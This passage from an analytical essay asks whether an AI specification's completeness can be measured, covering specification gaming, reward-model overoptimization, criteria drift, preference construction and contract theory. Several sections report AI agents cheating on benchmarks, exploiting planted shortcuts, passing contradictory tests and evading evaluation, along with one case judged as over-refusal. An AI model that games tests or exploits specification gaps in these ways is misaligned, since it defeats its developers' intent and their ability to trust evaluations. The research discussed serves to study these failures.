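Zhang and colleagues were most interested in requests on which all five models failed. If five very different answers all break the guidelines, the guidelines themselves may be at fault. In one such case, supplying risky information would break a safety rule, but refusing would break the instruction to "assume best intentions". Such cases were 4.6 times as common among requests with high disagreement as in a random sample, so disagreement is a useful way to decide which requests to read first. Still, on most requests with high disagreement, at least one model did not fail.

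In other cases, very different answers all passed. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some also suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves, and others only refused. The guidelines are incomplete here if OpenAI wants its models to offer such help, but not if it is equally content with either answer.

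The evidence that these gaps are real comes from the three judges and the researchers' own reading of examples. The judges often disagreed, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Among the requests with the most disagreement, all five models failed in 9.7 per cent of cases by majority vote, but in 49.4 per cent if one judge's objection was enough. One of the judges, OpenAI's o3, was also one of the five models tested.

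Zhang and colleagues concluded that most of the judges' disputes came from different interpretations of the guidelines, not carelessness. For example, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge approved the answer because it contained no false statements, while another objected that leaving out established science was itself inaccurate. Such disagreement is good evidence that the wording is unclear, but neither the judges nor the researchers could say which reading OpenAI had intended.

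The study also found a case in which the five OpenAI models behaved alike and still failed. All of them refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The refusals fit the guidelines' emphasis on factual accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues argue that refusing breaks other principles, including one that no topic is off limits. A search for disagreement alone would have missed this request. The judges could flag it only because OpenAI had remembered to write a principle they could compare the refusals with.

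## Does the rate of specification gaming measure completeness?

Readers of a specification won't expose an assumption they all share, but a system optimising for a high score may exploit a gap they missed. An evaluator could therefore let capable systems optimise the specification and count how often they game it. A low rate would suggest that few gaps remain.

One confirmed case of gaming proves that a specification is incomplete, just as one rejected output does. The rate is harder to interpret because counting a case requires judging that the system met the specification in a way the author did not intend. The count also depends on how capable the system is, how much effort it spends and how readily it uses loopholes.

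### Three time horizons from one set of runs

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, had to make such decisions in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models software tasks and estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures and reports the task length at which the model should succeed half the time, known as its 50% time horizon. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same framework, and the model's time horizon depended on how METR scored those runs:

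| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. An invented example shows how they can differ so much. Suppose a model attempts a long task six times. It succeeds once and fails twice without cheating, and succeeds three times by cheating. Its success rate is 17 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 33 per cent if the evaluator discards those runs, and 67 per cent if cheating counts as success. If the model cheats all six times, discarding the runs leaves no data on that task. METR lost its data on several informative long tasks this way, which partly explains the very wide interval in the middle row.

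*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR normally classifies runs. METR runs each task six times. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide the scores. For this task suite, METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints.

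This definition works for tasks with explicit rules, but it is less useful for finding rules that nobody wrote. When the help-desk program deletes a customer's records, it exploits no bug and does nothing its instructions forbid. A reviewer could reasonably record that run as an ordinary success.

### Deciding which successes were unintended

Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with the robot that flipped its Lego block at one end and Move 37, which surprised human experts when the Go program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol, at the other. They say there is no objective way to distinguish between such solutions. Both satisfied the specification in an unexpected way, and observers call only the block flip gaming because they know the designers wanted the blocks stacked.

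Even the people who wrote a task sometimes can't tell whether a model gamed it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a programming task where models often tried to read an answer file that didn't exist. METR counted these attempts as gaming, even though they couldn't succeed. In another task, models often used operations that the instructions prohibited. METR couldn't tell whether they were exploiting a weak scorer or had forgotten the rule, so it left the task out of its results. Either decision could reasonably have gone the other way, which would have changed the measured rate.

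Reviewers also have to find the suspicious runs. METR compared two methods on the same set of runs by an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A search for abnormally high scores found three genuine cases of gaming, and a language model that read the transcripts found four. Two cases were on both lists, so the methods found five different cases in total. The capture–recapture formula estimates 3 × 4 / 2 = 6 cases, so both methods may have missed one. The estimate is unreliable with so few cases, but METR also warned that its count might be significantly too low.

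CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, found that its model reviewers identified unintended solutions more reliably when it gave them the intended solution. Reviewers can be given one when a benchmark comes with a solution file, but someone writing an ordinary specification may have nothing similar to give them.

CAISI also found that some of its rules were too broad. One cybersecurity benchmark had a rule against looking up any additional information about a vulnerability. CAISI thought it reasonable to download the affected program's source code, as human researchers often do, so it rewrote the rule to allow this. A model that downloads the code would therefore have a lower recorded rate of cheating under the new rule, even if its behaviour did not change.

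Using more judges doesn't always settle the rate of specification gaming. *ProgramBench* (2026) tests whether models can rebuild existing programs from scratch, and in one experiment it gave them internet access. A majority of nine model judges flagged cheating on 20 to 36 per cent of tasks for the three stronger models. The judges disagreed on 40 to 57 per cent of tasks, so the rate could be very different if the rule required only one judge to flag a task, or all nine.

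### Planting a true reward

Experimenters can avoid most of these disputes by choosing a true reward themselves, training a system on a different one, and observing what happens to the true reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, created nine such pairs of rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They made the systems more capable, mainly by enlarging their neural networks.

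In one traffic simulation, the true reward depended on the average journey time, but the system was rewarded for the average speed of the cars. Smaller networks let cars merge onto a highway, which slightly slowed the traffic already there. Larger networks stopped the merging cars. This raised the average speed, because most cars were already on the highway, but the stopped cars never got anywhere, so the average journey took longer. An evaluator who tested only the smaller networks would have missed the problem.

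Pan and colleagues deliberately misspecified nine rewards. As the systems' ability increased, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those five, behaviour changed suddenly. These sudden changes make it hard to predict a stronger system's behaviour from a weaker system's gaming rate. In the remaining four cases, the true reward did not fall despite the misspecification.

The outcome also depends on which kind of ability increases. One of the four apparently harmless rewards gave too little weight to smooth movement in the Atari game. Increasing network size did not lower the true reward in that case, but Pan and colleagues report that longer training on a reward of this description eventually did.

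No simple formula expresses what people want from a language model, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as a stand-in for it. A reward model is a neural network that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. Their "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network), labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model and tracked the language model's score under the gold model.

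The gold score rose at first and then fell. In one set of experiments, the language model wrote n responses to each prompt and kept the one that the smaller reward model scored highest. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moved the language model from its original behaviour with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for this procedure is log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gold score closely followed

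R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the smaller reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value of 0 at d = α/β. They chose this formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

For example, let α be 1 and β be 0.4:

| Responses to choose from (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 0.00 |
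| 60,000 | 3.16 | −0.84 |

The reward model is the same in all three rows. Depending on how hard the evaluator searches, it appears helpful, useless or harmful.

A larger language model did not make the problem worse in these experiments. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the original behaviour with 6 billion parameters as with 1.2 billion. Pan and colleagues found a different pattern in five of their simulations, so an evaluator can't assume that model size always has the same effect.

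Later work with larger models concentrates on how much preference data a reward model needs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained smaller models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. They also proved, for a simplified model in which the values of responses are independent and normally distributed, that the average improvement in gold reward is at most

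σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted divergence from the original behaviour, σ is the spread of gold rewards, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a particular prompt. If K is large and pM is 1,000, the limit is 3.9σ. Increasing pM to a million raises it only to 5.4σ. A curve of this shape fits the experimental results with an R² of 97 to 99 per cent.

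These results predict the gold model's scores. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't capture differences between the gold model's labels and what people intend. If the gold model overrated confident falsehoods, its labels would teach the smaller reward models to do the same, and the gold score could keep rising as the language model became less truthful.

### One set of gaps, seven agents

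Recent experiments have planted gaps in the specifications given to AI agents that can write and run code. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) asked seven agents to build prediction programs that scored as well as possible on a public test. Each task contained a shortcut that raised the public score but didn't work on hidden data. Two model judges were given the public and hidden scores and decided whether each final program relied on gaming.

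Overall, 57.1 per cent of runs were judged to have gamed the specification. The rate ranged from 20.8 per cent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, although every agent faced the same types of task with the same planted shortcuts. Part of the difference came from effort. Kimi recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs, and its rate in the rest was 46.8 per cent. An evaluator who used only Kimi might have thought the tasks much harder to game than they were.

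The rate also varied with the type of shortcut. It was 82.5 and 72.5 per cent on the two types of task that contained a genuine pattern for the agents to learn, but only 16.3 per cent on the third, where the data were random and an honest agent could do no better than chance. In the third type, agents often looked at the test's answers, but the judges were told not to count this as gaming if the final program didn't benefit from it. The two judges still disagreed more on these tasks than on the others, with one putting the rate at 11.7 per cent and the other at 21.0 per cent, so planting the shortcut had not eliminated the need for judgement, though it had reduced it.

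In half of the runs, Prasad and colleagues added a rule against relying on such shortcuts. With the rule, the overall rate fell from 60.2 to 54.0 per cent. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2 to 37.8 per cent, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1 to 59.4 per cent, though its margins of error overlap. If the rule counts as part of the specification, GPT-5.4's results suggest that the rule closed a gap, but DeepSeek's do not. Testing two specifications with the same agent makes the comparison fairer, but the ranking may differ with another agent.

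### Tests that contradict the task

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) identified violations without a judge. They altered the tests in two programming benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, so that the tests contradicted the written task. For example, the task requires a function to return 2 for a particular input, but the altered test requires 3. They instructed the model to follow the written task and report faulty tests. A correct program fails the altered test, so a program that passes has violated the task.

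The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5 varied widely:

| Benchmark and alteration | Conditions | Programs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one expected result changed | Strict instructions | 76% |
| SWE-bench, a contradictory test added | Strict instructions | 54% |
| SWE-bench, a contradictory test added | Strict instructions and an option to stop and ask for human help | 9% |
| LiveCodeBench, one expected result changed | Strict instructions | 2.9% |
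| LiveCodeBench, a contradictory test added | Loose instructions | 92% |
| LiveCodeBench, a contradictory test added | Strict instructions | 1% |

Every program that passes these tests fails the written task, so as specifications on their own the tests are as bad as they could be. Yet the rate of specification gaming on the same altered tests can be 92 or 1 per cent, depending on the accompanying instructions. A low rate may mean only that the model noticed the contradiction and declined to exploit it. The stricter instructions worked less well for another OpenAI model, o3, whose rate fell from above 85 to 33 per cent, so the rate depends on the model even if the instructions are counted as part of an improved specification.

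More capable models generally cheated more often, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. A developer can therefore reduce the gaming rate by changing the model, without fixing any gap in the tests. These models date from 2025, but several newer agents still take shortcuts in more than half of their BaitBench runs.

The rule that any pass is a violation depends on the altered tests working. Zhong and colleagues removed some altered SWE-bench tests because the original repair, or no repair, could pass them. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded another 54 of 348 tasks with one changed result and 66 of 348 with a contradictory test, because the altered test files were broken. A file that won't run can make a model look honest, since even a program written to exploit the test may fail. Zhong and colleagues also found that when they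 hid the tests, the few programs that passed mostly seemed to be attempts to handle unexpected cases rather than to cheat.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) extends the planting of shortcuts beyond programming tests. It plants known shortcuts in existing environments so that software can check whether a system took one. The count is repeatable, but it covers only the shortcuts the experimenters planted.

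### Comparing methods with planted gaps

Planted objectives are very useful for comparing methods. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested their procedure for repairing reward functions in simulations that Pan and colleagues built. Those simulations include a true reward, so Hatgis-Kessell's team could see which repair produced the best behaviour.

Zhong and colleagues used their known violations to test two language models as monitors. The monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of the violations on LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42 to 65 per cent on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. These detection rates can help correct a count for the violations that a monitor misses, provided that it catches new violations at the same rate.

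An evaluator can test a completeness score by removing an important requirement from a specification and checking whether the score falls. If it doesn't, the score has missed a known gap. Gleave and colleagues exposed a weakness of EPIC in a similar way when they built the Mirage reward function. Four of the misspecified rewards in Pan and colleagues' experiments caused no fall in the true reward. They would be a similar test for the gaming rate, which might not have detected any of them.

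But success in such a test doesn't measure how complete a real specification is. Suppose an evaluator removes ten requirements from the help-desk firm's instructions and finds that agents exploit nine of the resulting gaps. She has learned how often agents exploit the gaps she made. But the instructions already failed to protect customers' records before she started, an omission that isn't among the ten.

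### Could varied planted gaps calibrate a score?

Someone might reply that engineers calibrate instruments on known samples before using them on unknown ones. An evaluator could likewise plant many gaps of different kinds, measure the proportion that agents discover, and use it to estimate how many real gaps remain.

Suppose the agents find 80 of 100 planted gaps and 8 real gaps that nobody planted. If real gaps are as easy to find as planted ones, there are 10 real gaps in total, and 2 remain. But if agents find only 20 per cent of real gaps, there are 40, and 32 remain. The observations are the same in both cases, so the estimate depends on an assumption about the gaps that nobody has found, as it does in capture–recapture.

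There is good reason to doubt that real gaps are as easy to find as planted ones. Experimenters can plant only gaps they have thought of, while the gaps left in a carefully checked specification are ones its author and reviewers overlooked. Someone must also recognise each real gap when an agent exploits it. If the reviewers never look at customers' records, the agents could delete them in every run without adding to the count of 8.

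Planting a wider variety of gaps would help, but the evaluator would still need to know how common each kind is in real specifications. Pan and colleagues sorted their nine misspecified rewards into three kinds:

| Fault in the reward | Cases | Cases where the true reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the right considerations the wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| Uses the wrong measure of what matters | 4 | 3 |
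| Covers only part of the relevant area | 1 | 1 |

These numbers are too small to establish general rates, but they show how calibration could mislead. An evaluator who planted only wrong weights would expect about a quarter of faults to cause visible harm, and one who planted only wrong measures would expect three-quarters.

A stricter test would leave some kinds of gap out of the calibration and check whether the score still predicts how agents respond to them. Independent teams could plant these gaps without knowing how the score works. A score that passed would deserve more trust than one tested only on the kinds used in calibration. Passing could be difficult, judging by BaitBench, where rates of 82.5 and 72.5 per cent on two types of task would have poorly predicted the 16.3 per cent on the third.

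Gaps that people found only after a specification was in use would make better samples than invented ones, because real authors overlooked them. A firm could put each gap back into the old specification and test whether the score detects it. But the collection would still contain only gaps that somebody noticed.

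## What if there is no settled intention to compare with?

An evaluator who looks for gaps assumes that a specification's author wants something the specification fails to secure. The two-objectives argument also relied on the assumption that she holds one of the objectives. But the help-desk firm's manager may never have weighed closed tickets against customers' goodwill. If so, the weight w in x + w·y does not yet exist for the evaluator to discover, and a regret that depends on it has no correct value.

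Some claims hold even without a settled intention. Suppose that nothing the manager thinks or has said determines w more precisely than a range of 0.8 to 1.2. Policy B is worth 7, and policy A, which the program follows, is worth at most 6, so A is the wrong policy whatever she decides. Its regret ranges from 1 to 3.6, and investigation can't narrow that range because there is nothing more to discover. Asking her more questions might narrow it, but only by prompting her to decide.

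### Criteria that form during judging

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that builds automatic checks for a language model's outputs. The main task was to extract named entities, such as people and companies, from 100 tweets. EvalGen suggested criteria, which the practitioners edited. They also marked outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen chose the checks that best matched their marks.

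The criteria changed as the practitioners graded outputs, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine practitioners wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first marked down any output that contained an entity other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

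The added criteria are compatible with a settled intention, since people can recognise an objective they failed to list. The loosened rule is harder to explain that way. Suppose a specification requires more than half of the entities to be proper nouns, and a model returns "Nike, Paris, shoes". The specification accepts this output, so it was incomplete by the practitioners' first standard, but the same specification may be complete by their later one. If the model had returned only proper nouns, they might never have loosened the rule.

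One practitioner twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks. An evaluator who used those marks as a reference would be enforcing a criterion the practitioner no longer held.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before judging outputs. Their study of nine people, in sessions of about an hour, can't establish this, but it does show that experienced practitioners may start without settled criteria. They also doubt that more time would help, comparing the practitioners to courts, which keep meeting new cases, but they didn't test this. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) found that scientists' preferences among research ideas drifted between two rounds of rating, but two rounds can't show whether criteria eventually settle. Each scientist rated only one idea twice, and familiarity with it may explain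 some of the change.

Evidence on a much larger scale comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and can vote that both are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed. In fourteen pairs that people judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent. An evaluator who used these votes as a failure rate would think that the models were failing about 50 per cent more often. The trend also appeared among votes from the same network address, which the site uses to identify a voter, so new voters alone don't explain it.

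In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Voters had become harder to satisfy without changing which model they preferred. This matters for judging completeness because people may change their minds about whether an output is acceptable even if they still agree on which of two outputs is better.

### Answers that depend on the question

People can also give conflicting answers within a single session. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews experiments in which people chose between two bets and also named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. In an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, with chips worth 25 cents, one pair was:

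| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11/12 to win 12 chips | 1/12 to lose 24 chips | 9 chips |
| Long shot | 2/12 to win 79 chips | 10/12 to lose 5 chips | 9 chips |

People chose the two bets about equally often. Yet 87 per cent of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot. If people had been indifferent and answered at random, they would have put the higher price on each bet about half the time.

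Suppose a specification makes a program take the safer bet for one of these people. The specification has no regret if we judge it by her choice, but it selected the worse bet if we judge it by her prices. Both judgments are based on her own responses, so an evaluator can't determine the score by asking whose intention counts.

Economists suspected a flaw in the experiments. David Grether and Charles Plott added financial incentives and other controls, and still found the reversals. Later experimenters eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But the reversals would disappear whether such a market helped people discover what they wanted all along or trained them to be consistent.

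In "The Construction of Preference", Slovic favours the view that people often construct preferences as they answer. This is also the main theme of a later book with the same title, edited by Lichtenstein and Slovic. Simon et al. (2008) suggest that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand, without binding themselves in future decisions. If so, a completeness score from one session may not apply to the next.

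The evidence casts most doubt on settled intentions in close trade-offs, where a small change in the weights changes which policy is best. Both bets in the casino, for example, had the same average value. People still have some clear preferences, and customers plainly don't want their records deleted without warning.

### Options nobody has ranked

The manager might find policies B and C equally good, or she might have no view about which is better. A small improvement to B, such as an extra tenth of a ticket, can distinguish these cases. If she was indifferent, she should now prefer B. If she still can't choose, she wasn't indifferent, and no single w describes her preferences.

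Every w from 0.8 to 1.2 fits her preferences equally well, so C is worth anywhere from 6.4 to 7.6, while B is worth 7, or 7.1 after the improvement. C is better than B at some of these weights and worse at others, so a specification that selects B is neither definitely complete nor definitely incomplete.

A similar problem can arise when several people are involved, even if each has a settled view. In Shankar and colleagues' study, two practitioners each had a criterion against hashtags. One wanted the model to leave out "Nike" if it appeared in the tweet as "#Nike", while the other wanted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol. This suited only the second practitioner. If the two had been designing one product together, there would have been no single intention to compare the check with.

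A vote sometimes settles such disputes. If three managers agree on x + w·y but put w at 0, 0.8 and 3, their favourite policies are A, B and C respectively, and B beats each of the others by two votes to one. But suppose they care about other things too, and rank the policies as follows:

- The first manager prefers A to B and B to C.
- The second prefers B to C and C to A.
- The third prefers C to A and A to B.

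Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever policy the specification selects, a majority prefers another. Every specification that selects one of these policies is therefore incomplete when judged by majority preference.

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) draw on the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen to argue that people's assessments of their own welfare don't add up to a coherent measure of social welfare unless somebody makes a collective judgement about which values to pursue. A firm can make that judgement by adopting a rule or putting one manager in charge. Completeness is then relative to that rule or manager, and colleagues who lost the argument may reasonably regard the same specification as incomplete.

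### Intentions that a reward cannot express

An author may know exactly what she wants and still be unable to write it as a reward function. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step (the state, the action and possibly the next state). One kind of task they consider is a set of acceptable policies, and they show that for some such sets, no Markov reward ranks exactly those policies at the top.

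One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies take a different action in each state. Picture a robot that visits two rooms in turn and presses a left or right button in each. Its author accepts left then right, or right then left, but not the same button twice. Let the two buttons earn a and b in the first room, and c and d in the second, after any discounting. The acceptable policies earn a + d and b + c, and the unacceptable ones earn a + c and b + d. But

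(a + d) + (b + c) = (a + c) + (b + d),

so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones. The same difficulty arises on a grid if the author wants a robot always to move in one direction and doesn't mind which.

A reward function for the button task can still be complete in the sense used for Lahiri's postconditions. The author could reward only left in the first room and right in the second. A robot that maximises this reward does something she accepts, though the reward excludes another policy she would have welcomed. The result does rule out a Markov reward function that expresses her whole intention, so an evaluator would have no true reward to put into a metric such as EPIC.

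Adding memory removes the obstacle. If the state in the second room records which button the robot pressed in the first, a reward for pressing the other one works. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient procedure that, for a finite environment, finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. Someone must first supply the acceptable policies, so the procedure checks whether a reward can express an intention already stated in full. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task may be expressible in each of several environments even if no single reward works in all of them.

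Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identify exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent. They consider preferences over prospects, which are probability distributions over sequences of events. A Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, reproduces the preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. (The completeness axiom concerns the author's preferences and has nothing to do with whether her specification is complete.)

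| Axiom | What it requires | An intention that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The author prefers one of any two prospects or is indifferent | She has no view about how to rank justice against mercy |
| Transitivity | If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C | The three managers' majority preference |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same third one doesn't change which she prefers | Close as many tickets as possible while keeping average goodwill at 0 or above |
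| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B | No number of closed tickets justifies any risk of a death |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same event before two futures multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ between 0 and 1 | Press a different button in each room |

The last axiom rules out the button task because changing the first press reverses the author's preference for the second. She prefers right after left and left after right. Multiplying a difference by a number between 0 and 1 can shrink it to zero but can't reverse it.

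Independence rules out an ordinary kind of instruction. Under the rule about average goodwill, the manager prefers B to A, because A's goodwill of −5 breaks the condition. If the program instead follows C 70 per cent of the time and A or B the rest, the mixture with A closes 5.8 tickets and has a goodwill of 0.6, while the mixture with B closes 4.9 and has a goodwill of 2.1. Both mixtures meet the condition, so she prefers the one with A. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with constraints can violate independence.

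An author whose preferences break that axiom hasn't necessarily made a mistake. She may need a form of specification that can state a constraint separately. But if her preferences break the completeness axiom, no form of specification can express the rankings she lacks.

### Filling the gaps later

Lawyers and economists have long worked with documents that leave things unsettled. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. People who write contracts can't foresee everything, and covering what they do foresee costs money. Sometimes they leave a question open on purpose because they expect a court, or the parties themselves, to have better information when it arises. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the same analysis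 to language models and describes complete contracts as practically infeasible for them.

Other people and institutions fill the gaps in a specification. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a familiar example in which a robot rewarded for moving boxes knocks over a vase in its path because the reward doesn't mention vases. A worker paid by the box would walk around the vase. Her contract doesn't mention vases either, but courts and customs supply implied terms that she can predict. Those terms depend on the circumstances. If the boxes held urgent medical equipment, most people would excuse breaking the vase, unless perhaps it was sacred.

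On this view, a specification is better judged by whether it and the institutions around it lead to acceptable results as cases arise than by whether it was complete when written. The pea contract works well enough because the parties can rely on a shared way of handling surprises. Adding terms to a contract can even make it worse. If a school adds a term to teachers' contracts that ties pay to test scores, it may get less of the creative teaching that it can't measure.

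A court can award damages for the vase later, but the robot has to move now. If the help-desk program meets a case its instructions don't cover and deletes a customer's only records, a later ruling can assign blame but can't restore them. When a system acts before anyone has interpreted its instructions, its action settles, in effect, what the instructions left open.

The firm could tell the program to stop and ask whenever the instructions don't cover a case. That helps only if the program can detect such cases, and stopping can itself do harm, for example when a customer has a legal right to have her data deleted by a deadline. Alternatively, the program could predict how people would fill the gap, as the worker does. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recommend research on this, and an evaluator could test it by comparing the program's choices with later rulings on the same cases. But that would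 measure the program against what a community would accept, which may differ from what the author wanted. A community might tolerate a firm that sends its customers daily advertisements even if the firm's owner would hate it.

So the contract view gives a good reason not to require a text to cover every case in advance. But it doesn't remove the need to assess what a system will do in the meantime, particularly when its actions are irreversible.

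### Does past use fix what someone meant?

Relying on earlier rulings raises an older philosophical problem. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke presents an argument he drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein's work. A person who has only ever added numbers below 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. If so, her answer should be 5.

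Her past sums fit both rules. She might recall telling herself to count two heaps of marbles together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. Any finite record of use fits indefinitely many rules that differ on cases she has never encountered.

The evaluator who couldn't tell whether the manager's w was 0.7 or 0.9 may only have lacked evidence, since the manager's mind might have held the answer. Kripke's sceptic, by contrast, lets the investigator know everything about the speaker's past behaviour and mental life, and still argues that nothing in it makes "plus" the rule she meant. If the sceptic is right, an intention that had to cover new cases would be unsettled even if its owner felt certain.

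One leading reply is that she meant addition because, even before anyone asked her about 68 and 57, she was disposed to answer 125. Kripke objects that people are also disposed to make mistakes, and someone who regularly forgets to carry a digit still means addition. Defenders can count only the answers she would give in good conditions, when she is attentive and has plenty of time. But they can't define those conditions as the ones in which she follows the rule correctly, since that would assume what they set out to explain. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer met a related obstacle and couldn't separate a person's wants from her errors, even with a complete account of what she would do.

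Kripke's argument, if sound, applies to all meaning, including the meaning of "regret" and "reward". It therefore gives an engineer who is content to say that "plus" means addition no special reason to distrust completeness scores. The evidence that people's criteria shift is more worrying because it concerns particular people and decisions. Still, Kripke's argument shows that a record of accepted outputs can't simply replace the intention, because the record covers new cases only when combined with a rule for extending it.

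### Three possible standards

An evaluator could define completeness relative to a judgement made by a named person on a stated date. A report might read, "On 3 March, the help-desk manager saw the closed tickets, the goodwill scores and a log of deletions, and preferred B to A." This judgement exists, other people can check it, and they could attribute a different verdict in June to a change in the manager rather than in the specification. Chen and colleagues recommend dating verdicts on whether an output is acceptable, and having judges rate fixed reference items alongside new ones. In their Chatbot Arena data, correcting each model's votes by the trend in votes on other models reduced the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points.

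That correction keeps the standard fixed but doesn't make it a good one. The manager may have been tired or badly informed on 3 March, and a firm that wants a high score can look for a lenient manager. The report also has to record how the evaluator asked the question, because people can choose one bet over another and still put a higher price on the one they rejected.

The evaluator could instead ask what the author would accept on reflection. This allows for people correcting themselves, as when a manager approves a policy, learns that it deletes records, and says that she was wrong to approve it from the start. But nobody can observe what an author would conclude after ideal reflection, and there may be more than one such conclusion. The practitioners who loosened their rule about proper nouns did so after seeing what the model produced, and might have kept the rule if they had seen better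 outputs first.

An evaluator can test whether reflection leads to a single intention by showing similar judges the same cases in different orders and giving them time to revise. If the judges end up with different criteria, reflection does not identify a single intention to compare with. If they agree, that is some evidence that it does, though they may all lack the same piece of information.

The remaining option is to make no claim about completeness. This is honest when the score depends on a choice that nobody has made, and the evaluator can still report particular defects. But the firm has to decide whether to release its program, and refusing every comparison would discard some sound ones. For example, the manager may have no settled view on whether B is better than C, but A is worse than B at every weight she might adopt.
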